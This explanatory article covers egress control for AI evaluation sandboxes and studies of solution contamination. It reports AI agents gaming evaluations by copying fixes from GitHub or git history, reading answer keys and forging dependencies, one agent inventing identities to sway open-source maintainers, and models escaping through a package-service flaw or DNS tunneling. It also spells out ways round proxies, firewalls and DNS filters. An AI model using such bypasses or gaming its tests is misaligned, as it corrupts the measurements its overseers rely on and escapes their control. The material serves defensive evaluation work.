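# Network egress control for AI evaluation sandboxes: allowlists, proxies and package mirrors

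## What does it mean to control a sandbox's outbound traffic?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that it uses over many steps to carry out a task. Companies and government institutes test agents on tasks with checkable results, such as fixing a bug in a program or breaking into a server that the testers deliberately made vulnerable. The agent writes its own commands and nobody reviews them before they run, so testers run them in a sandbox, which is an isolated container or virtual machine. Traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress, and controlling it means deciding which outbound connections succeed. The cautious approach starts with default deny, a policy that blocks every connection not expressly permitted, and adds an allowlist of permitted destinations or kinds of request.

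Network rules are only part of a sandbox's isolation. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes open-source testing software called Inspect. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model has, how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on, and what the sandbox can reach over the network. A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another. For example, a container may be very hard to break out of and still have unrestricted internet access.

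### One coding task from start to score

The evaluation harness is the program that sets a task, runs the agent on it and scores the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the agent harness, or scaffold, which handles the model's tool calls and returns the results. Testing "an agent" means testing the model and the scaffold together. The scorer, which Anthropic calls a "grader", is the logic that determines whether an attempt succeeded.

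In a task like those in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports from popular Python projects, the harness starts a sandbox containing the project's source code from before the bug was fixed. It sends the bug report to the model, which responds with a command, such as a search for the function that misformats small decimal numbers. The harness runs the command in the sandbox and sends back the output. This repeats until the model has edited a few lines and signals that it has finished. The harness then restores the project's test files, because agents sometimes edit them. CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST) found such edits in its own logs. Finally, the scorer runs the tests, and the attempt passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the others still do.

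Egress control applies to the sandbox's outbound traffic, not to the harness's connection to the model. The harness has to reach the model, which usually runs on its developer's servers, but the sandbox does not. The evaluation organisation METR runs its tests on a platform called Hawk. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the harness process is trusted, makes every call to the model and has open egress, while the sandbox holds no model credentials and starts with no internet access. Commands enter the sandbox through a management channel that the network policy does not affect. An agent can therefore work in a sandbox with no network access.

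The main reason to give a sandbox network access is to let agents install software. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents most often used internet access to install additional packages.

### One package installation, seen from outside

Suppose the project's tests need a library that the sandbox lacks, and the agent runs `pip install`. Python's usual installer, pip, fetches packages by default from PyPI, Python's main package registry (a public service from which people install software). The command sets off a sequence of network events, each of which gives different information to an observer outside the sandbox (a firewall, name server or proxy that the evaluator runs).

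A package install starts with a name lookup. The installer has the registry's name, pypi.org, but connections go to numeric addresses. The sandbox therefore sends a query, usually unencrypted, to a DNS resolver, a server that turns names into addresses. The resolver's operator can read the name and refuse to answer. DNS filtering uses this to control which host names a sandbox can turn into addresses. A program that already has the address can skip the lookup.

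Next the installer opens a connection to the address it received, normally on port 443, the port for encrypted web traffic. A firewall can read the address and port and drop the packets. It often cannot tell from the address which site the installer is contacting, because many servers host several domains at the same address.

The client and server then set up an encrypted session using TLS, the protocol behind "https". The client's opening message includes the name of the site it wants, in a readable field called Server Name Indication (SNI). The client has to name the site because one network address may serve many "virtual" servers, as Eastlake explained in *TLS Extension Definitions* (2011). Current TLS encrypts most of the rest of this exchange, including the server's certificate, so SNI is the clearest remaining sign of where the connection is going. A filter can read it and cut the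 connection if the name is not on the allowlist. However, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, specifies an optional extension that encrypts the opening message too. When this is used with encrypted DNS, an observer can tell which hosting provider a client is contacting, but not which of that provider's sites.

Inside the session, the installer sends an HTTP request for the project's page, at an address of the form pypi.org/simple/ followed by the package name. The reply lists a link for each available file, usually with a hash, a short fingerprint for checking that the download is intact. An outside observer can measure the size and timing of this encrypted traffic but can't read the request's path or method. The observer therefore can't easily tell which package was requested and has no direct way to tell a download from an upload. Rules that depend on the path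 or method need TLS interception, in which a proxy decrypts the traffic, checks it and encrypts it again before passing it on.

The download comes last, and it may involve a different host. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API* doesn't restrict where files are hosted relative to the index, and PyPI serves them from files.pythonhosted.org. pip therefore has to repeat the lookup, connection and handshake for that second host. If an allowlist contains only pypi.org, pip can list every version of a package but can't download any of them. The sample allowlist in METR's *Isolation Levels* includes both hosts to allow package installation. Once pip has the file, it reads the package's list of dependencies and repeats the process for each one it still needs.

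### Two purposes that need different rules

Restricting egress also affects what enters a sandbox, because every request that leaves brings a reply back. Evaluators restrict egress for two reasons, one concerning what leaves the sandbox and the other what comes back.

Evaluators control a sandbox's outbound traffic for two reasons. The first is to keep the score valid, since a pass no longer measures skill if the agent can download the answer. The second is containment, which means keeping the agent's actions and data from reaching systems outside the test. NVIDIA gives the standard security argument that blocking connections to arbitrary sites prevents code in a sandbox from sending data out or opening a remote shell unless it has a further exploit. UK AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in a hacking exercise where it had deliberately switched internet access on. ComplexDiscovery's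 *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes the most serious, in which an agent invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of real open-source projects. The attempts failed. No agent escaped its sandbox, and with the network open, none needed to.

A rule can serve one of these purposes and do nothing for the other. METR's proxy can let a sandbox run `git clone`, which copies a project in from the code-hosting site GitHub, while blocking `git push`, which publishes changes out. This rule is sensible for containment but imperfect, since METR notes that limiting the request method does not limit what an address or a header can carry out. It does almost nothing to protect the score on the bug-fixing task, because the project's current source code is on GitHub with the fix already in it, and the agent needs only to clone it.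 Something very similar happened in the summer of 2026, when the testing firm Frontier Security evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An allowlist meant for package maintenance left GitHub reachable, and the model cloned the benchmark's own repository and read the answer key. ComplexDiscovery rightly declines to call this an escape.

Blocking a site can also make an evaluation more valid without containing the agent. The *Background* section of CAISI's study of cheating reports that scores fell when Scale AI, an evaluation company, blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmark datasets. Such a block can stop an agent from looking up answers on that site, but if nothing else is blocked, the agent can still send data to every other site.

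### Solution contamination

NIST's CAISI calls the validity failure solution contamination. It occurs when an agent solves a task with information that goes beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what would be available in the real situation the task imitates. The comparison with the real situation matters most here, because a programmer fixing a bug can read documentation and install libraries but can't look up how somebody else will fix the same bug next month. An agent working on a historical bug with a live connection can look up the later fix.

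CAISI found that agents did this in two ways. OpenAI's o3 model fetched the latest version of a library's code directly from GitHub, and it used package managers to install the newest release and then read the source. This led to a successful solution on only two of 498 tasks, both with o3, although CAISI cautions that its search tool may have missed cases. On Cybench, a benchmark built from past hacking competitions, o3 and GPT-5 found walkthroughs online and copied the secret string that counts as the answer.

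Package installs are hard to control with network rules. Installing a dependency and installing a release that already contains the fix both use the same registry and the same method, and the requests differ only in the package and version they name. An allowlist of host names therefore can't distinguish them. A registry snapshot from before the fix can block the answer, as can a rule that refuses the package under repair.

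Solution contamination is easy to confuse with training-data contamination and grader gaming. Training-data contamination means that the benchmark was in the model's training data, which no sandbox rule can undo. Solution contamination happens during the test, so it can affect a benchmark newer than the model. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* uses "grader gaming" to mean exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by disabling a check so that the tests pass. This requires no outside information. CAISI counts both grader gaming and solution contamination as cheating because of their effect on the measurement, whether or not the model broke a stated rule.

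Some solution contamination comes from files already in the sandbox, so even blocking all network access would not prevent it. Agents have found later fixes in the code's version history, and CAISI found the solution string for one of its own Cybench tasks in a configuration file the agent could open.

### Four postures, from loosest to strictest

With an open internet connection, the installation above runs exactly as it would on a laptop. CAISI used to run SWE-bench Verified this way so that agents could install what the tasks required. For some tasks, full access is necessary or is the most realistic way to find the upper limit of what a model can do. However, it also lets the agent look up published answers and connect to other people's computers.

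An allowlist enforced through an egress proxy is tighter. The proxy is a server outside the sandbox that receives its outbound requests and forwards only the permitted ones. CAISI has chosen a version of this approach for its cybersecurity evaluations, which allow package installation and access to a set of specific domains. A complete ban would have deprived agents of useful resources. CAISI's logs recorded them consulting software documentation and, in cryptography challenges, using FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers, much as a human competitor might. However, an allowlist can permit more than intended. Docker, whose container software includes a proxy of this kind, warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com allows all the content on it, including anything users have uploaded.

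In the third posture, the sandbox can reach only a package mirror, an internal copy of a registry that the installer uses instead of pypi.org. The encrypted session ends at a machine the evaluator runs, so the evaluator can now see the name and version of every requested package. If the mirror is a pull-through cache, it fetches a package from the public registry when somebody first requests it, so today's release, including any bug fix in it, is still available unless a further rule excludes it. A frozen snapshot is fixed at a chosen date and never fetches anything new. The cache also needs its own connection to the outside, so a flaw in the cache can give the sandbox a way out. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited a flaw in such a package service, reached the internet and taken test answers from Hugging Face's database.

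The strictest option is an offline, or air-gapped, run, in which the sandbox has no network route outside itself. Every package must be in the sandbox's image before the agent starts, so the agent can't install a library that nobody anticipated. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations this way. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access when it learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they were running it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting, and scores reported under its name had come from both conditions.

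An agent in an offline sandbox may still have network access. Some model developers offer web search and code execution tools that run on the developers' own servers, and a model can use these through the harness without sending any traffic out of the sandbox. METR advises evaluators to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access.

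## How much do scores change when agents can reach the internet?

On public coding benchmarks, blocking access to the internet and the project's later history has lowered some models' scores by 10 to 20 percentage points and left others almost unchanged. The drop does not accurately measure how much of the score came from cheating, because some of the lost points have other causes and models still solve many of the tasks they had copied answers for after the source is removed.

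### Cursor's audit and rerun

The best-known figures come from *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026), a post on the blog of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool and sells its own coding model, Composer 2.5. The main benchmark was SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI designed as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 actively maintained projects, and the official fixes often span several files (Dan, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026).

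Jain first had a language model audit 731 runs by Opus 4.8 Max (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting). The auditor saw the problem statement and the agent's full trajectory (the record of everything it did), but not whether the attempt had passed. It judged that in 63% of successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix rather than derived it. The agent did this in two main ways. "In 57% of the trajectories", Jain writes, it found the merged change or the corrected source file on the public web and reproduced it nearly verbatim. "In 9% of trajectories" it searched the version history that came with the task, found the future commit that fixed the bug and extracted the patch. As worded, these two figures are shares of all runs, so they are not a breakdown of the 63%, which is a share of successful runs.

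Jain then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness. Before the agent started, the harness replaced the project's version history with a single commit, restoring the original only for scoring. It also blocked network access except through a proxy that let the agent install dependencies from allowlisted package registries. Jain did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

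| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | not given | not given | under 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
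| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

The drops are uneven enough to change the models' ranking. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting in Jain's full list for SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 ranks ninth in the standard harness and last in the strict one. Someone choosing a model by the standard scores would have picked it over Opus 4.6, which beats it by more than four points in the strict harness, where agents can't reach the answers.

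Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since the post recommends benchmarks built from non-public code and names Cursor's own CursorBench as an example. But Cursor's model, Composer, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, and Jain says that Cursor does not treat the model's standard score there as reliable.

A bigger weakness is that Jain reports no check of the auditor against human reviewers. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on similar tools in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. Their scanners found real flaws in five widely used benchmarks but missed others, and accuracy varied substantially between benchmarks and models. The 63% is therefore an estimate with an unknown error. The score drops are firmer evidence because they don't depend on the auditor.

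### Why 63% copied does not mean 63% undeserved

If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1% score, about 55 of those points came from passes with a retrieved fix. Yet the score fell by only 14 points in the strict harness, so Opus 4.8 could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, found the same pattern while repairing SWE-Bench Pro. A frontier model had copied official solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so about a third of the copied passes depended on copying. Measuring that share requires a rerun, because an audit only counts how often an agent looks things up.

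Some of the lost points may also reflect flaws in the benchmark more than in the model. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. In one common defect, the hidden tests require details missing from the task description, so they reject an agent's own correct fix but accept a copy of the official one, which contains those details. OpenAI does not connect its audit to network access, but cutting the network seems bound to lower the score on such a task without exposing any lack of skill.

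Dan and colleagues describe a task of this kind. The agent had to list installed macOS applications and, if an application's name was unreadable, use its directory's name instead. Following the instruction, agents returned "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample" because the official fix removed the ".app" ending, a step the instruction did not mention. No configuration the team tried had solved the original task. After they corrected the instruction, all five systems in their comparison solved it.

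SWE-Bench Pro Verified, by Zheng, Shang and colleagues, is another repaired version of the benchmark. It blocks code-hosting sites, hides test files and rewrites parts of 102 tasks. Dan and colleagues report that once leakage was blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes, a net loss of 171 passes. Because the repair hides files as well as blocking sites, the loss reflects leakage in general, not just network lookups.

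### Answers that were already in the container

Cursor's strict harness has the same problem because it sealed the version history and restricted the network at the same time. The 14.1-point drop therefore can't be attributed to either change alone.

Access to a repository's version history can inflate a score substantially, even without network access. In May 2026 the AI company Poolside noticed that the SWE-Bench Pro score of a training run of its Laguna M.1 model had risen 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, traced the rise to the task images, which still contained the repository's version history up to the day it was copied. The agent searched that history for the name of the function it needed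 to change, found the commit and read the solution.

After Poolside removed the later history, a review of further runs found agents trying to clone the projects from GitHub. When GitHub was blocked, agents tried web archives, the code host Bitbucket and package registries, though not all of these attempts worked. Poolside's post doesn't report scores after each fix, so it shows that these routes exist but not how much each one raised scores.

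Agents can also find solutions in files outside the version history. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes one run in which a model copied a working implementation from a directory of build files, and another in which the missing code was in a parallel source directory. The fix was to delete those copies along with the history that revealed the solutions.

Sometimes software left in the container leads an agent to use the network. In one case from Jain, the task was to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. The sandbox had a copy of jq that already included the fix, so the bug would not reproduce. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and looked for the solution online.

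The 9% figure for history mining also reflects Cursor's use of old SWE-bench task images, made before the maintainers removed future commits. Evaluators using current images should see less history mining.

### Changing only the network

*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, is the cleanest test of the network's own effect. The researchers removed future commits from the sandbox in every condition, then switched outbound access on or off. They tested three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on SWE-bench Multilingual, with three runs per task and two prompts. The ordinary prompt neither allowed nor forbade looking up solutions. The other added an instruction to write an original solution and not to consult the project's public repository, later commits or remembered code.

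| Model | Ordinary prompt, network on | Ordinary prompt, network off | Originality prompt, network on | Originality prompt, network off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 79.0% |

With the ordinary prompt, turning off the network lowered scores by 9.4 to 12.7 points, as large a drop as any Cursor measured on the same benchmark with both changes combined. The models and prompts differ, so this doesn't show how much each change contributed to Cursor's drops. But combined with Cursor's finding that web lookups were far more common than history mining, it makes the network restriction the more likely cause of most of the loss.

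How much scores change depends on whether the answer is online. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 original tasks, switching off the network lowered the same models' scores by only 1.5 to 4.4 points.

In all these comparisons, an agent without a network loses documentation as well as answers, and might score lower for that reason. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), whose evaluations ban web fetching, notes that some bug reports contain links or images that the agent then cannot open. But lost documentation seems to have mattered little on SWE-bench Multilingual. In the two right-hand columns, where agents had the originality prompt, turning the network on raised two models' scores by only 0.3 points and lowered the third's by 2.1.

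This evidence is good but not conclusive. The prompt also instructs agents to make no attempt to access external "hints or information in any way", which could discourage them from reading legitimate documentation too. The evidence also doesn't cover everything that Cursor's strict harness removed. Cursor cut the project's history to one commit, whereas Ludwig and colleagues left in place the earlier history, which a programmer would ordinarily consult to find out why a piece of code looks the way it does.

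With the ordinary prompt, the models attempted a shortcut in about 59% to 91% of runs, whether the network was on or off. Without the network, they searched local version history for the fix more often, but never succeeded because the history did not contain it. They also successfully reconstructed the fix from memory more often, with the Qwen model's rate rising from 20.7% to 33.9% of runs. These percentages come from a panel of three language models, whose judgments were least reliable for the Qwen model's runs with the ordinary prompt and no network. On a sample of those runs, human reviewers agreed with the panel about success only 70% of the time. Still, a score from a closed sandbox can include remembered fixes.

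A closed network can also introduce a new error. Dan and colleagues found that agents unable to download a dependency sometimes forged one, for example by editing the local store of downloaded modules. The tests then passed in the agent's own sandbox but failed when the team applied the agent's patch to a clean container and reran them.

### Smaller effects in earlier studies and in web search

CAISI's cases, published in late 2025, are far rarer than Cursor's. The two fixes that o3 looked up on SWE-bench Verified are 0.4% of the tasks, so removing them would barely change its score. On Cybench, CAISI counted three solutions that GPT-5 found online and one that o3 did. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so with one attempt at each, a single copied answer adds 2.5 points to the score. CAISI took these counts from old logs, in which the number of attempts varied by model. It also found that unsuccessful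 attempts to look up answers were much more common than successful ones.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI tested three Perplexity agents that search the web to answer questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, the agents retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark with its answers for about 3.4% of questions. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked those questions again, accuracy on them fell by approximately 15%.

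That last number applies only to the contaminated questions. Averaged over the whole benchmark, it comes to roughly half a point. Han and colleagues argue that this can still matter, because leading models on that benchmark are sometimes only a point or two apart. The block was a search filter rather than a sandbox rule, because Perplexity's agents search from the company's own servers.

Removing search altogether had a much bigger effect. Perplexity's most thorough agent scored about three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it. Much of that gain may come from ordinary research, but some probably comes from leakage, since scores also fell when the researchers excluded pages published after the benchmark came out. Perplexity's date filter relies on incomplete page data, so the division between research and leakage is rough.

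A follow-up by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, estimated score inflation of up to 4% on medical and scientific questions. On one old medical benchmark, their agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Their estimate compares questions with and without signs of leakage and assumes that both groups were equally hard. Han and colleagues' method is stronger because they asked the same questions twice.

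### Do newer models look up more answers?

Jain concludes that the behavior is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models. The Claude results are consistent with this. On SWE-Bench Pro, the score dropped by less than one point for Opus 4.6 and by 14.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max. The drop also tended to be larger at higher effort settings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 points at high effort and 9.1 at maximum. But OpenAI's GPT models did not show the same increase, and other research is divided. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites both Cursor's result and a study of coding agents that found less cheating in more capable models.

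Sources disagree even about Opus 4.8. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from large projects such as Linux, with the network blocked and the history cleaned. Nearly every model still tried to find the official fix. Opus 4.8 did not, apart from one inspection of installed packages that Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui infers that recent Claude models no longer have this problem.

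Cursor's 731 audited runs make that hard to accept as a general claim. Gui's agents could read files but not edit them, and they worked under different instructions, which can matter a lot. Jain found that telling a model to work without stopping increased its attempts to cheat. How often a model looks up answers seems to depend on the prompt and the task as well as the model, so a rate from one harness may not apply to another.

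SWE-Bench Pro may no longer be hard enough to show how much internet access raises the strongest models' scores. On the repaired 642-task version by Dan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 runs when the network was open and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. When the sandbox could reach only the model, it solved 99.4% of the tasks, so copying could add at most 0.6 points. Haiku 5.5, the weakest model in the same comparison, scored 87.2%, so an open network could still inflate its score considerably.

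## How are blocked connections enforced, and what can DNS filtering do?

An evaluator can block a sandbox's connections when a program requests one from the operating system, when packets leave the sandbox, or when the host machine forwards them. Rules at each point normally match numeric addresses and ports. DNS filtering adds rules about host names, but the system still has to turn each permitted name into addresses, and the lookup itself can carry data out of the sandbox.

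### Why the agent must not be able to change the rules

The easiest way to send a sandbox's traffic through a proxy is to set environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which hold the proxy's address. Most programs that download from the web, including pip and curl, read these variables and use the proxy, but nothing forces them to. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by simedw, a blogger at the AI company V7, gives a short Python program that ignores the variables, connects directly to another site and sends it a secret. An agent can also change the variables.

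Proxy variables therefore help programs connect but don't stop them from bypassing the proxy. V7's system keeps the variables in the sandbox for convenience and uses a separate network rule to drop every packet not addressed to the proxy. Under such a rule, a program that ignores the variables can't connect at all. METR notes that some programs, such as Java clients and `ssh`, can't reach a named host through Hawk's proxy because they ignore the variables.

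The agent must not be able to change the network rule, because agents often run commands as root, the administrator account inside the container. If root also has CAP_NET_ADMIN, the Linux permission to change network settings, it can delete a firewall rule in its own container. V7's design assumes that the sandbox lacks this permission and cannot use the host's own network connection or edit the host's firewall.

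Hawk has two isolation levels, standard and strict. At the strict level, METR lets the agent run as root but removes most of root's usual powers, and Hawk overwrites any extra privileges that a task gave its own containers. If a sandbox runs in an optional Kata virtual machine, the host machine enforces the network rules from outside it. On two of Hawk's three Kata networks, a filter also blocks certain system calls, even from root, including `setns`, which moves a process into another namespace, such as one with a different network.

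OpenSandbox, an open-source sandbox system, runs its egress filter in a container beside the agent's. The two containers share a network namespace, so they use the same interfaces and firewall rules. This setup can be safe only if the agent's container lacks permission to change those interfaces and rules.

### Interfaces, firewalls and system calls

The simplest way to block connections is to give the sandbox no network interface. Docker does this when a container's configuration includes `network_mode: none`, which leaves no traffic to filter.

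Docker also offers an "internal" network, on which containers can reach one another but have no default route to the outside. An evaluator can put the agent on the internal network and connect the proxy to both that network and an ordinary one, which seems to make the proxy the only way out. However, simedw lists several gaps:

- Docker still gives each container on the network a DNS resolver.
- The agent can reach any port that the proxy's container exposes, and anything else on the same network.
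- The agent may be able to reach services on the host machine through the host's own address on that network.
- Firewall rules written for IPv4, the older addressing system, don't touch IPv6 traffic.

V7 closes these gaps with firewall rules on the host. Linux handles traffic that the host passes on (the FORWARD chain) separately from traffic addressed to the host itself (the INPUT chain), so both need rules. Each agent run gets its own virtual network, and the host checks forwarded packets roughly in this order:

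1. Accept packets that belong to connections already open, and loopback traffic, which a machine sends to itself.
2. Drop ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`, because a program can hide other data in it.
3. Drop UDP, which deliberately disables ordinary DNS.
4. Drop new TCP connections if the sandbox opens them too fast or has too many at once.
5. Accept a connection to the proxy's address and port. Log and drop everything else.

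The list of accepted destinations has only one entry. A separate INPUT rule blocks traffic to the host except on the proxy's port, and V7 turns off IPv6 on the sandbox's network. Docker's own sandboxes for agents similarly block raw TCP and UDP connections to external services, leaving only a filtering HTTP proxy.

A sandbox can also block a connection before any packet exists. To open a connection, a program asks the operating system's kernel through a system call named `connect`. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a defense for coding agents that intercepts these calls with seccomp, a Linux feature for filtering system calls. The kernel passes each `connect` call to a supervising process before carrying it out, and the supervisor allows only connections to the loopback address and to a proxy. In the paper's implementation, the agent's tools run in a different container from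 the supervisor, so an attacker who controls a tool can't switch the supervisor off.

Firewalls and `connect` rules cannot distinguish connections by purpose. Joos and Pradel point out that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as a connection to some address on port 443. AgentBouncer and V7 therefore both use the low-level rule to force traffic through a proxy, which checks individual requests.

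### Kubernetes policies match addresses

Large evaluations often run on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a cluster of machines called nodes. Kubernetes groups containers into pods. A network policy selects pods by label and lists the connections they may make.

Standard Kubernetes network policies can specify IP address ranges but not domains. *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy*, from Agent Sandbox, an open-source project for running agents on Kubernetes, explains that a cluster needs an extension to allow github.com by name. A common choice is Cilium, a network plug-in whose own policies can specify domains. Once any Cilium egress rule selects a pod, Cilium blocks all of that pod's outbound traffic except what the rules allow. The pod's policy doesn't apply to the container image download, which the node performs, so a sandbox can start from a public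 image and still have no internet access.

Agent Sandbox warns that clusters without a policy engine silently ignore network policies. This failure is dangerous because the configuration looks correct and everything the agent needs still works. According to Agent Sandbox, a sandbox also should not share its node's network, because that would give it access to the cloud provider's metadata server and to services that listen only on that machine.

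### From a permitted name to a permitted address

The simplest DNS filtering controls only the resolver, so it doesn't stop a program from connecting to a blocked host whose IP address it already has. OpenSandbox's documentation describes a filter at this stage, with the DNS part working and the network-level part still planned.

Cilium connects the two steps by watching DNS answers and opening the addresses they contain. Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies* uses the example of a pod that may reach only api.github.com:

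1. The pod looks up a name, and Cilium routes the query through a DNS proxy on the same node.
2. The proxy checks the name against the policy's rule for lookups and forwards a permitted query to the cluster's resolver.
3. When the answer comes back, Cilium records the addresses in it and how long they remain valid, a period known as the time to live.
4. If the name also matches the policy's rule for connections, Cilium adds those addresses to the ones the pod may contact.
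5. The pod opens a connection, and Cilium forwards or drops the packets according to the destination address.

A successful lookup therefore doesn't show that a connection is allowed. In the example, the policy permits lookups of any name, but only api.github.com replies, while a request to support.github.com times out. Agent Sandbox demonstrates this with two sandboxes that try to clone a project from GitHub. Both resolve the name, but only the one with a matching connection rule completes the clone. The other succeeds once the operator adds a rule for it. Without the lookup rule, even the permitted clone fails because the pod can't resolve the name.

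Patterns need care as well. In Cilium, `*.github.com` covers support.github.com but not github.com itself, and not names with a further level such as a.b.github.com.

### Shared addresses, changing addresses and missing lookups

Cilium converts a name rule into an address rule, and Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* states that name rules have all the limitations of address rules. The most serious is that many sites can share one address. Suppose an evaluator permits a documentation site whose hosting company serves thousands of other sites from the same address. Once the sandbox looks up the permitted name, the address is open, and a program can connect to it and request one of the other sites.

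Checking the name in the opening TLS message (the SNI field) narrows this gap. On the Kata network that METR calls "open", Cilium checks the SNI on port 443 and the equivalent header in unencrypted web requests on port 80. But the client writes the SNI field, so it can put a permitted name there and then request another site inside the encrypted session. This works if the hosting company's servers accept the mismatch. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), a paper on an open-source sandbox for agents, lists this trick, called domain fronting, among the known weak points of domain allowlists. Stopping it requires a proxy that can read the encrypted request, or a host that refuses mismatched names.

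Large services often change IP addresses, so a handwritten list of allowed addresses goes out of date. It may then block the permitted site or allow connections to whoever uses the old address next. Cilium avoids most of this problem by basing its rules on DNS answers and respecting their time to live. A program that stores an address for a long time may still need to look the name up again.

Under Cilium, connecting to an address without any lookup normally fails, because no DNS answer has opened it. However, according to Cilium's code documentation, the agent that Cilium runs on each node pools DNS data from all the node's pods when it works out the rules. One sandbox's lookup can therefore open an address for another sandbox whose policy permits the same name. Calico, another plug-in, also shares its cache across a node. Tigera's *DNS policy* describes a setup in which a name rule matches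 only intermittently, when another pod on the node happens to have looked up the name.

This doesn't add any names to a sandbox's allowlist, so it is a minor security problem. It is more of a problem for reproducibility, because a program that uses a stored address could work in one run and fail in the next, depending on which other sandboxes share the node.

The addresses in a DNS answer matter too, because whoever controls a permitted name's DNS records can point it to internal addresses. A blog post by datosh shows a cluster's own resolver returning 169.254.169.254 for a name that spells out that address. Cloud providers use this address for instance metadata, which on Amazon's cloud can include temporary credentials for the account. A name rule broad enough to cover the cluster's own names might therefore allow access to the metadata server.

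One remedy is a standing block on sensitive addresses. In Cilium, a deny rule overrides any rule that would permit the same traffic. V7's proxy resolves each name itself, refuses any that lead to private or other non-public addresses, and connects to the exact address it checked. Connecting to the checked address prevents DNS rebinding, in which a name resolves to a harmless address when the filter checks it and to an internal one when the program connects.

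### Lookups that carry data out

Suppose an agent has a password to send to the owner of example.net, and the firewall blocks every connection to that owner's servers. The agent looks up a name made of the password followed by ".example.net". The sandbox's resolver has no stored answer, so it forwards the query to example.net's name server, where the owner can read the password. The reply can carry data back. This is transitive access, which means reaching a forbidden destination through a permitted service that can reach it. A DNS name holds only about 250 characters, so a large file takes many lookups, but a password or a short test answer fits in one.

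According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot by tunneling through DNS, which the sandbox's network filter did not cover. The security company Check Point had found a similar channel in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. VPN Central's *ChatGPT flaw allowed silent data exfiltration* reports that the channel could also carry commands into that environment and their results back out.

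Cilium's example policy limits connections to a single host but permits every DNS lookup, which leaves this channel open. An operator can tighten the policy by permitting lookups only of the exact names on the allowlist, so that an agent can put almost no text of its own in a query. A pattern such as `*.example.net` is less safe because the agent can replace the asterisk with any text, and the query still goes to example.net's name server.

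A stricter remedy is to have no resolver in the sandbox. V7 removes the resolver settings and drops DNS traffic at the firewall. It puts the proxy's address in a local file, `/etc/hosts`, so programs can still find the proxy. Tracekit Box gets the same result by giving its virtual machine no network card.

The proxy then has to resolve names on the sandbox's behalf, using the host name that a program sends in its web request. Some clients need a setting to stop them from trying to resolve the name first, and simedw gives Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as an example. If the proxy resolves a name before checking the allowlist, the lookup has already delivered the data by the time the proxy refuses the connection. Ghosh's proxy therefore waits to resolve an unlisted name until the system's policy checker and a person have both approved the connection.

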